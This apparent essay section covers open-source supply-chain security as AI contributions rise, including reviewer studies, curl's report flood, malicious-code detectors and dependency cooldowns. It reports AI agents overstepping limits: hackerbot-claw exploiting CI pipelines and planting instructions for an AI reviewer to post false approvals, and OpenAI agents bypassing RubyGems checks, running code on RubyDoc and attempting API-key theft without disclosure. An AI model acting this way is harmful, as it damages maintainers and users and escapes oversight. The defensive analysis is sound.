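Researchers have measured how many AI-written patches projects receive and what maintainers do with them, though nobody can count the AI agents that pass for ordinary newcomers. If the number of patches grows faster than the number of reviewers, each patch gets less attention, which helps a patient attacker. Some projects have responded with stricter rules, and many now also use AI to review code.

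### More patches for the same reviewers

OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests in two months, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues in total. They used earlier trends to estimate what 2025 would have looked like if AI tools had not become routine. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share that maintainers merged fell. One-time contributors did worst, with a merge rate about 18% below the estimate. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, but maintainers' blog and mailing list posts from the time also point to AI.

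Maintainers call the worst submissions "AI slop". In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop, and found 1,786. Contributors opened 13 of them in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the monthly figure then levelled off. Only 76 of the projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. These figures are a minimum, because many maintainers close such submissions without labelling them.

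Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests, which they had judged to be slop. They typically closed one within about six and a half hours. In 439 cases they gave no reason, and in 117 they said only that the change looked AI-generated. They suspected malicious code in only three. Maintainers who sort submissions this quickly are mostly looking for signs of carelessness, which a patient attacker's patches wouldn't show.

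Agents' pull requests in general do better than that, though usually worse than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares the two in five projects during the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Someone other than the author commented on or reviewed about nine in ten of each kind, but formally approved only 35% of the agents' and 53% of the people's. At least 27% of the people's pull requests were therefore merged without anyone else's recorded approval, compared with at least 6% of the agents'. Some of those people were presumably the projects' own maintainers.

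Acceptance also varies a lot between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average rates from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for Codex. Nearly all the agent pull requests in the five projects came from a third agent, Devin. Some of the difference between agents may reflect who used each one and for what. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a fairer comparison, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same authors' other work on the same projects.

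Coding agents have improved a great deal since this data was collected, so maintainers probably have reason to reject fewer agent-written patches now. That doesn't necessarily reduce their work, because they can close a patch within seconds if it fails its tests but have to read it if it passes.

### Curl's reports got better, and the work got harder

For six years, the download tool curl paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Then it began receiving AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and Afroz and colleagues write that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to GitHub, but GitHub lacked features it needed. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, without the rewards.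 By then far fewer reports were coming in.

The relief didn't last, and by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. In October, curl received about ten a day for several days in a row.

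The new reports are mostly accurate. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much. The bounty's end did not reduce the number of reports for long. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards of any kind.

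Accurate reports take longer to handle because somebody has to work out whether each one describes a security flaw or an ordinary bug. In his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg said this takes hours to days per report and listed more than two dozen other projects under the same pressure, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He also quoted an estimate by the company Contrast Security for an AI scan of one large business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting the findings, without fixing any, would cost $128,000 if an engineer spent half an hour on each, about 400 times as much as the scan.

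Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and says the project's main maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage. AI-assisted pull requests were also rising steeply. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg says some contributors seemed not to understand the changes their agents had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

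### Rules that a liar can ignore

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular GitHub projects and found 118 with rules about AI contributions. Of these, 78% allow AI and 22% discourage or forbid it. About half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% require a person to be involved, which usually means the contributor must have read the code and be able to explain it.

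*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises a study by Robles and German of why projects adopt such rules. Projects want to protect their maintainers' time and be able to hold someone responsible for each change. They also worry about legal risk and about losing the small tasks on which newcomers learn. Another study cited in the same paper linked explicit policies with more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. But contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 14% of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, and did so after a maintainer asked in fewer than 2% more. Some of the rest may not have involved AI, because the researchers relied on maintainers' judgement about what was AI-written.

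Other projects restrict who can contribute. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* announced that maintainers could limit pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off. It also describes Vouch, a system by Mitchell Hashimoto in which newcomers can't take part until a trusted maintainer vouches for them.

These measures were mostly a response to careless contributors. Someone who is prepared to lie can get round them, with varying amounts of effort.

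| Response | How it helps reviewers | What an attacker who lies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure of AI use | They know what they are reading | Keep quiet about the AI |
| Ban AI contributions | They receive fewer of them | Claim to have written the code |
| Limit open pull requests | No single account can flood them | Work slowly, or use more accounts |
| Require contributors to explain their code | People who don't understand their own patches give up | Understand the patch, or pass on an AI's explanation |
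| Require someone to vouch for newcomers | Strangers need a sponsor first | Win over one trusted person |
| Close the project to outsiders | Outside submissions stop | Get recruited, or steal a member's account |

Someone willing to lie can get around the first two rules with almost no effort. The rules may still help indirectly, because a maintainer who catches someone breaking them can remove that person without having to prove intent to harm. A limit on open pull requests would have held back Kai Gritun only in projects where it had several pull requests open, and would not affect an attacker who sends one patch every two weeks.

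Vouching is a more serious obstacle. An agent that sends single patches to 95 projects would need a sponsor in each one, unless the projects accepted one another's recommendations. But vouching would not have stopped a patient attacker like Jia Tan, whom Lasse Collin was publicly praising within eight months of the first patch.

Closing a project keeps strangers out most effectively but has the greatest drawbacks. Afroz and colleagues point out that projects find their future maintainers among outside contributors, so a closed project gradually loses the people who could have shared the work. It may end up with a single exhausted maintainer, as XZ Utils did. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hurt sincere first-time contributors most.

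### How much are people still reading?

Many projects already leave some code review to AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests from AI agents and from people in the same projects. Among those with any recorded review, AI was the only reviewer for 58% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. About a quarter of the comments that people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably read more of these pull requests than the figures show.

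On the other hand, a comment from a person's account may not have been written by a person. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in the crewAI project, a maintainer's account had posted a review by "a crew of AI Agents" on 220 of 283 agent pull requests. On 162 of them, nobody else had commented. A review from a second account is therefore poor evidence that a second person read the change, which weakens the two-person rule.

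*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses code review to estimate how much attention people still pay to open-source AI research projects. By mid-2026, at least 17% of these projects' pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The number of comments fell to 46% of its early 2024 level on pull requests without traces of AI and 36% on those with them. Reviewers may be reading less closely, or the patches may need less discussion.

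AI reviewers don't seem to have lightened maintainers' work overall. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied what happened after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. At first, projects that adopted it received many more pull requests, perhaps because contributors could expect an instant response. Later, people sent fewer while automated accounts kept sending more. Reviews became faster for people's pull requests but slower for those from automated accounts. Most of these accounts follow fixed rules to do routine jobs, and AI agents wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests in the data, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI reviewers handle agents' work.

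The quality of AI reviews has been uneven. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, maintainers merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. This difference is weak evidence about review quality, because a change that nobody cares about is likely to get only an automatic review. The paper also found that, for 12 of the 13 AI reviewers, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,416 comments by automated reviewers and found no meaningful link between the quality of the comments and whether the pull request succeeded, which may mean that maintainers pay little attention to them.

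### How well does AI spot malicious code?

Merge rates don't show whether an AI reviewer would notice a backdoor. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has published more relevant figures. Its own projects receive nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes how an AI model reads each change, along with details such as who wrote it, and classifies it as harmless or malicious. If the change is classified as malicious, the system alerts Datadog's security staff and explains why.

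Datadog's staff built a test set of several hundred changes and labelled them by hand. Some were real attacks, some were imitations written by people or AI, and the rest were harmless, including some that looked risky. The system classified more than 99.3% correctly, but most of the changes were harmless, so a system that called everything harmless would also have scored well. Lamb and colleagues therefore also give a "balanced accuracy" of over 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes the system caught and the share of harmless ones it passed.

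They report a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, so the system passed nearly all the harmless changes. For the average to be 93.5%, it must have caught about 87% of the malicious ones. Together, the two accuracy figures imply that only about one in 20 test changes was malicious, so the 87% is a rough estimate based on a few dozen attacks at most.

The low rate of false alarms may be the more impressive result. An early version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which at Datadog's scale would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. At 0.03%, there are about three. If one real attack arrived each year, the security staff would investigate about 156 false alarms a year and have an 87% chance of being alerted to the attack. A company with a security team can easily handle that, but a volunteer would find it harder.

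Datadog later added a second stage, described in *From single pull requests to full software packages* by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates the changes it flags, for example by looking up the author's history or checking whether someone quietly reversed an earlier commit. In a test on 690 changes, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. Those percentages correspond to 18 mistakes without the second stage and one with it, so the system apparently missed one malicious change in both cases. The second stage can't catch changes that the first model misses, because the stronger model only investigates flagged ones.

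The two-stage system can also scan whole packages from npm and PyPI. It detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection, and in May 2026 it flagged a compromised version of the node-ipc package within five minutes. Doutre and colleagues say the system is "not foolproof".

All these figures come from a company that sells the technology. Confirmed attacks are also probably easier to detect than unnoticed ones, so a system that catches 95% of confirmed attacks might catch a much smaller share of attacks hidden as well as the one on xz.

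Curl's maintainers provided a more independent check of an AI scanner, though the scanner was looking for honest mistakes. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was "completely wrong". The scanner was therefore good at finding faults but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. A maintainer who applied the fix suggested in the wrong report without reading it would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability the report described.

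### What an AI reviewer would have made of xz

A reviewer like Datadog's has a clear advantage over the human reviewers in earlier experiments because it looks for malicious code in every change without being reminded. It might well have flagged a build script that searched a folder of test data for something to run. But the attacker kept that script out of the repository, so a system that read only pull requests and commits would have missed it. A scanner that compared each release tarball with the previous one might have caught it, although the test files themselves were unreadable to both language models and people.

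An AI reviewer that considers the author's history could also go easy on trusted colleagues, as human reviewers do. When an AI agent attacked Datadog's projects in early 2026, the AI reviewer's second stage counted the account's age of seven days and its lack of followers as evidence against it. Account age and followers are sensible clues, but by February 2024 they would have counted in Jia Tan's favour. A project could avoid this by having the AI judge the code once without any information about its author.

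An AI reviewer offers little protection against a maintainer who can dismiss its warnings or switch it off, unless its warnings also go to someone outside the project. At Datadog, they go to a security team that had no part in writing the code. In a small project they would go to the maintainers, and at XZ Utils Jia Tan had already arranged to receive the reports from Google's testing service.

Text inside a submission can also mislead an AI reviewer. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) advises projects to plan for this by using recent models, which are harder to mislead, giving the AI only the tools it needs and no access to passwords or keys, and treating its output as untrusted. These precautions limit the damage a misled reviewer can do, but its verdict may still be wrong, so a project shouldn't merge a change just because an AI has approved it.

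### A second opinion from the same model

A second AI reviewer helps less if it is a copy of the first, because their mistakes won't be independent. If each reviewer misses 13% of malicious changes, two that made their mistakes independently would both miss only 1.7%. But suppose that 10% of malicious changes are of a kind the model always misses, and that its other misses are random. A second copy would then reduce the misses from 13% to just over 10%, and even a hundred copies could not reduce them below 10%.

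Nobody has measured how large this shared part is for malicious code, but there is some evidence from other kinds of review. Xu and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers' judgements were more alike than human reviewers' and that superficial rewriting with AI could change their scores. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which language models preferred machine-written CVs to human-written ones. If models show the same preference when they read code, an AI reviewer may be too lenient with an agent's patches, especially when both use the same model. The reviewer might also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake.

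An attacker who can privately use the same AI reviewer as a project can also check whether it flags a change before submitting it. Jia Tan had no comparable way to test what Collin would notice. A project can make this testing harder by keeping private its choice of reviewer and the instructions it gives the reviewer.

Using different models together should help, depending on how a project combines them. Datadog's two stages usually run on different models, and both must flag a change before the system raises an alarm, so the second stage removes false alarms without catching more attacks. To catch more, a project would have to investigate whenever either model flags a change. If each model raised false alarms on 0.03% of changes, Datadog would get at most about six a week instead of three. The extra work would be worthwhile if the models make different mistakes. Lamb and colleagues found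 that switching between leading models mattered mainly for cost, which suggests that the models perform about equally well overall but doesn't show whether they miss the same attacks.

A human reviewer will probably share fewer of an AI's mistakes than a second AI would. People are good at asking why a project needs a change, and AI can read every line of a long patch. Using both works only if the person still reads the code, and a maintainer who sees "no problems found" on a hundred patches in a row will be tempted to stop.

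### Can a proof replace trust in the author?

Maintainers could also ask contributors to prove that their code is safe. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as "no input can make this program read outside its own memory", and a mathematical proof of it. A program called a proof checker verifies every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so both could come from an anonymous stranger or an AI agent.

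Such proofs have usually taken too much work for volunteer projects, because experts could spend years on a single program. AI models that write proofs could reduce that work, and the proof checker would still catch their mistakes. Trying to prove a statement about a program can also reveal bugs, because a false statement can't be proved.

A proof guarantees only the specific property that was proved. Suppose someone proves that a program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error while it does one thing at a time, whatever input it receives up to a set size. This is much stronger than testing, which can try only a sample of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other kinds of fault.

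A backdoor need not involve that kind of fault, since a login function can handle memory perfectly while secretly accepting an attacker's key. Ruling out such a backdoor would take a different statement, such as that the function admits only visitors whose keys are on the administrator's list. Someone would have to think of that statement, and reviewers would have to check that it meant what they intended. Checking the statement should be much easier than checking the code, since the statement might be ten lines long and the code thousands. A malicious maintainer could still weaken or remove the statement, so projects would need to review changes to the statements at least as carefully as they now review code.

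A proof about liblzma's source code would not have covered the altered build script, which took effect only when a distribution built the package. The proof would have remained valid for the source in the repository, but Debian's testers were running a different library.

To close that gap, a distribution would have to build the library from exactly the source the proof covers and confirm that the package it ships is identical to the result. Malka's comparison of two builds does roughly this. The comparison can't show that the repository's code is safe. A proof can show that the code has certain properties, but not that anyone is running it. Together they would cover more of the path from source code to user than either alone, but they would still rely on a compiler that hasn't been compromised.

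The proof would also have to cover the files that control the build. The stray full stop that disabled the Landlock protection was in one of those files, so a proof covering only the library's own code would have missed it.

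## What happens when code is merged, published and installed without a person?

Projects let software merge, publish and install code by rule for much of their routine work, so maintainers don't get a chance to read an AI reviewer's warning first. Developers were doing this long before AI agents arrived. It saves volunteers hours of dull work, but it also lets harmful code get from its author to somebody's computer in minutes, before anyone has looked at it.

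### Where nobody looks

An application with hundreds of dependencies may have several updates waiting on a given day. Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check the registries for new versions. When a bot finds one, it opens a pull request that changes the version number in the project's list of dependencies, and the pipeline runs the project's tests. Some maintainers approve each update themselves, while others let the bot merge it if the tests pass. The tests check whether the application still works, so they usually miss malware that steals passwords without breaking anything else.

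Reliable figures on how many projects merge updates automatically are hard to find. They would also be hard to interpret, because a maintainer who approves an update by hand may see little more than a changed version number. The new code is inside the package, which few people open. Automating the approval therefore often removes little code review, though a maintainer might have waited a few days or heard a warning before approving the update.

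Pipelines also run code that nobody has read, because testing a stranger's pull request requires running it, and maintainers like to see the result before they spend time on a review. Many pipelines publish a release soon after a maintainer merges a change, as TanStack's did.

Almost anyone with a registry account can publish a package, and other people can usually install it immediately. Most checking happens after publication. According to RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025), the Ruby registry's own systems detect 70–80% of the gems (Ruby packages) that it eventually removes. Other people find the rest. The figure excludes harmful gems that nobody has found.

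### Is detection faster than the spread?

The TanStack attacker took six minutes to publish, and the worm then spread to more than 170 packages by SLSA's count, or almost 400 according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. The keyv worm reached more than 430 packages within a day.

Security companies can also be quick, but even a short exposure is enough to reach many automated systems. Suppose that 10,000 projects each check for updates once a day, at evenly spread times, and merge whatever passes their tests. A malicious version that stays up for three hours will reach 1,250 of them. *Dependency cooldowns*, a guide to delaying updates, lists a backdoor in the Nx Console extension for the code editor VS Code that lasted 18 minutes, which would be enough to reach 125 projects in this example. If the malware is a worm, each of those projects may publish infected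 packages of its own, which somebody also has to find.

Faster detection reduces the number of victims but can't bring it to zero while some computers install new versions immediately. An attacker can also time the release, for example by publishing just before midnight if many bots start running then.

### An agent that attacked pipelines

On 20 February 2026 someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days the account looked for badly configured pipelines and attacked seven repositories, according to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026). The targets included Microsoft and Datadog projects, a popular list of software written in the language Go, and Trivy, a widely used scanner for known software vulnerabilities.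 Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

The evidence that an AI agent worked alone is mostly the account's own description. The account made six attempts on the Go list over 18 hours, and the last two succeeded after it changed its approach. An agent could do this without help once somebody had set it up, but so could a person with some scripts.

The attacker didn't need a reviewer's approval because the attacks worked without adding anything to the project's code, which is all that approval controls. Maintainers had set up their pipelines to run small jobs when a pull request arrived, such as checking its quality or fixing its formatting. GitHub offers two main ways to run such a job. One gives the job few permissions, and the other gives it the project's own permissions and access to the project's stored credentials, which is convenient if the job has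 to post a comment or correct a file. The second is safe only if the job never runs anything supplied by the person who opened the pull request.

Several of these jobs ran what the attacker supplied. Some ran a script that the attacker had altered in the pull request. Others took text that the attacker had chosen, such as a branch name, and ran part of it as a command. In some projects, anyone could start the job by posting a particular comment. Rejecting the pull requests an hour later would have made no difference, because the jobs had already run.

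Sharma's article gives three different totals for the successful attacks: at least four, five, and at least six of the seven. His results for each project explain most of the disagreement. The attacker's code certainly ran at Trivy, the Go list and a project called Akri. It probably ran at Microsoft and Datadog too, where the jobs paused for over two minutes at points that should have taken a moment, which brings the total to five. At RustPython, a version of the Python language, part of a command ran and then failed, and counting that as a success makes six. The total of four may come from an earlier version of the article, since the article is dated the day before the RustPython attack.

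The attack on the seventh project, ambient-code, targeted its AI reviewer. The attacker replaced a file of instructions that the reviewer read before starting work. The new instructions were to change the project's code and post a false approval. The reviewer, which ran on another Claude model, refused twice and warned the maintainers not to merge. The project had also limited the reviewer to reading and commenting, so it could not have changed any files even if it had obeyed. Sharma calls the reviewer's response the only defence that held, although his account includes this second one.

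### How the attacker took over Trivy

At 03:28 UTC on 28 February, one of Trivy's automatic jobs ran code from a hackerbot-claw pull request, and the code stole an access token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to change Trivy's repository without a pull request. The attacker then made the repository private, renamed it, put an empty one in its place and deleted all releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. A suspicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension also appeared on a public marketplace.

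Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, removed the extension, restored the repository and republished the latest version. It said people who had installed Trivy through a package manager should not be affected. The attacker also left a joking message on the project's front page, claiming to have found the token and revoked it for Trivy's own good. An attacker who wanted to reach Trivy's users could instead have avoided attention and tried to slip a small change into the next release.

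On 1 March, the day Sharma published his account, the open-source security foundation OpenSSF issued an advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026). It recommended that projects use the less privileged kind of job, require a maintainer's approval before running an outsider's code, and give each token only the permissions it needs. Limiting permissions would have helped Trivy even after the theft, because a token that could only read the code could not have deleted years of releases.

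Robinson's advice was good, but it relied on thousands of maintainers reading and applying it without a mistake. Ten weeks later, the TanStack attacker got in through the same kind of privileged job.

### Two thousand packages in two days

On 11 May 2026, the day of the TanStack attack, someone began flooding RubyGems with packages. The registry suspended new user registrations on 12 May and resumed them on 16 May. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported more than 500 junk packages, about as many as RubyGems removed at the time. Researchers later counted over 2,000 submitted on 11 and 12 May.

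The purpose of the packages was unclear. Ruby developers were not the target, since they had no reason to install a package with a name like oaibx0092307. Many of the packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket suggested that the purpose might be spam, a trial run for a worm, data collection using RubyGems for storage, or a test of how easily someone could abuse a registry.

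On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) gave a better explanation, arguing that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out the attack while looking up information. A separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that a package's settings file could make the site run a program during this process. The agents published packages that used RubyDoc's servers to fetch the council pages.

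Kitts and colleagues could examine only the packages, not the agents' reasoning. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. An AI-text detector classified a sample as entirely machine-written. Anyone could have added OpenAI's initials to mislead investigators, so the overlap with an earlier incident is stronger evidence. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-used German wiki to exchange messages. Agents that returned to RubyGems in June sought 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki and used similar methods to retrieve them.

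OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), it said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". That explanation fits the council calendars, but not the report by Kitts and colleagues that the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys (credentials that let a program act for a user) through a then unknown flaw. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, and the researchers don't know whether any attempt succeeded.

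People in the Ruby community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed RubyGems about the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records, even after the similar incidents that followed, or found it and did not disclose it. RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, so it could not have identified the source on its own.

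The attack worked without anyone having to trust the agents. They got round the email check that RubyGems uses to confirm new accounts, and could then publish packages without anyone's approval. RubyDoc's servers then processed packages that no developer would have chosen to install. RubyGems staff stopped the flood of packages by blocking all new sign-ups for four days, including those from honest users, but the agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

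### Waiting a week

The simplest defence against harmful new releases is a cooldown, a rule that a new version may be installed only after it has been public for a set time. If someone discovers the malware and the registry removes it before then, the user never receives it.

Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, credits the name "dependency cooldowns" to William Woodruff, who argues that they would stop most supply-chain attacks at almost no cost. According to earlyterms' *dependency cooldowns*, eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. That sample is small and could include only attacks that had been discovered, so it leaves out any that remain undetected after a cooldown ends.

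How well a cooldown on new versions protects developers depends on the kind of attack, as TanStack and xz show. An outside researcher described the malicious TanStack versions about half an hour after the first upload, and npm removed them some hours later. A developer with a seven-day cooldown could not have installed them until 18 May, and they were gone by then. The first backdoored version of xz, 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024. A seven-day cooldown would have ended on 2 March, 27 days before Andres Freund published his discovery of the backdoor.

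| Attack | Time from release to public warning | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | About half an hour | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| xz 5.6.1 | 20 days | Exposed for 19 days | Exposed for 13 days | Avoids it |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days | Exposed for 33 days | Exposed for 27 days | Exposed for 4 days |
| event-stream | Over ten weeks | Exposed for over nine weeks | Exposed for over nine weeks | Exposed for about six weeks |

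The TanStack attacker needed only minutes to collect credentials, so even a one-day wait would have defeated the attack. The xz attacker wanted lasting access to servers and had hidden the backdoor well enough to go unnoticed through a week of casual inspection. Slow release schedules kept xz out of the main editions of Debian and Red Hat by acting as a very long cooldown, but few developers would accept a wait that long for everything they install.

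Cooldowns also don't protect the other automatic steps. The hackerbot-claw attacks ran as soon as a pull request or comment arrived, and there was no new version to delay. A documentation service that processes every new package would have to add its own delay.

### Who finds the problem if everybody waits?

The usual objection to cooldowns is that they work because other people install new versions immediately. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls those people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" whose misfortune protects everyone else. According to this argument, if they all adopted cooldowns too, nobody would be left to discover the malware, and the attack would start a week later.

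Supporters reply that security companies, rather than victims, find most malicious packages. These companies scan new releases as soon as they appear and have no reason to wait. Datadog's scanner, for instance, flagged the harmful version of node-ipc in five minutes. If scanners find the malware, a week's delay protects everybody, even if every developer adopts it.

The reply is convincing for attacks like TanStack's but not for xz. No scanner caught the xz backdoor. Freund found it because he was running the new version and noticed its effects. If Debian's testers had all waited seven days to install that version, he would, other things being equal, have found the backdoor a week later, and the testers would have been exposed for just as long. A universal cooldown therefore gives scanners time to check a release before anyone installs it, but it doesn't help against attacks that only users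 can detect.

RubyGems' own systems detect 70–80% of the harmful gems that the registry removes. Security companies probably report some of the others, so victims and curious users may account for well under 30%. But most of the removed gems are likely to be crude, and the figure is little guide to how often scanners catch a package that an attacker has tested against them before publishing.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) accepts that people needn't rush to install the latest version, but doubts that delay is a real solution to malicious packages. One problem is that a cooldown protects only the developers who have set one. If the wait is useful because it gives scanners time to work, the registry could hold each upload until they had finished, which would also protect people who had never heard of cooldowns. Outside security companies would need early access to the uploads, or the registry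 would lose the help of the people who found the TanStack malware.

Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes releasing each new version to a small share of users first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The risk of going first would fall on users at random, instead of on those who don't know about the cooldown setting. Some users would also still install each version early, which would not happen if everyone used a cooldown. But fewer early users means fewer people who might notice something odd. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tracing a problem to its cause, a first stage of 100 users has only about a 1% chance of finding it. A phased rollout would need long stages to catch an attack like xz, and detecting quick attacks would still depend mostly on scanners.

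### When waiting is the bigger risk

A cooldown delays security fixes as well as malicious updates. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, so every computer that hasn't installed it becomes an easier target. Rietta (2026), in *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI*, argues that automated attackers have cut the time available to install a critical fix from weeks to hours. His firm sells security services, but if he is even roughly right, waiting seven days to install such a fix would be a serious mistake.

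Whether a cooldown is worthwhile depends partly on how likely attackers are to exploit known flaws while updates are delayed. Suppose a package has a 1% chance each year of publishing a malicious version, and a seven-day cooldown would avoid 80% of these, in line with Woodruff's eight out of ten. The cooldown then lowers the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points. If the package also publishes two serious security fixes a year, the cooldown leaves its users exposed to known flaws for 14 extra days. Assuming both kinds of attack do equal harm, the cooldown is worthwhile only when the chance that somebody exploits a known flaw is below about 0.06% a day, or 1 in 1,750. The chance may well be below that for a tool that runs on a developer's laptop and never accepts connections, but it is probably far above it for a public web server with a critical flaw.

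Developers could wait before installing ordinary updates but install security fixes immediately. pnpm and Yarn partly support this by letting developers exempt packages they name from the wait. But an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can get round the wait by describing a malicious version as an urgent fix, which many users would hurry to install. It is safer to make an exception only when an independent database lists the flaw, or to have a person check the few updates that can't wait before they are installed.

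### The new defaults

Developers could delay updates long before 2026, though not always for security. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that Depfu, an update bot, introduced a delay in 2019 to reduce the number of pull requests it sent. Renovate has also had a delay for years, and holds an update as "pending" until the version is old enough. Renovate's *minimum release age* explains that if only one of four updates is old enough, Renovate will propose that one and keep the others for later.

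The package managers followed after a series of attacks on npm. Willison lists seven that added a cooldown setting between September 2025 and February 2026, starting with pnpm and Yarn and ending with npm. *Dependency cooldowns* adds Homebrew and VS Code, and says that the practice has become a default across the industry. That slightly overstates the change, because a tool can offer the setting without turning it on by default. mcollina's guide, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, gives a default wait only for pnpm, which has held new versions back for one day since version 11.0. Mend, which develops Renovate, has made a three-day wait standard for npm packages, but only for users who choose its "best practices" configuration.

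Defaults matter because most people never change them, and a one-day wait before installing new releases would have been enough in the TanStack attack. The settings are also easy to get wrong, because npm counts the wait in days and pnpm counts it in minutes. A developer who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm will wait seven minutes instead of a week.

Builds can also fail when an update bot and a package manager have different cooldowns, the time each waits before accepting a new release. Classmethod's *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* describes how Dependabot can propose a version on the day it comes out and a project can merge it, but npm then won't install it because it is too new. A developer who doesn't know why the build is failing may switch the cooldown off. Setting the same cooldown in both tools solves the problem, and Datadog Security Labs notes that Dependabot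 allows different cooldowns for small and large updates.
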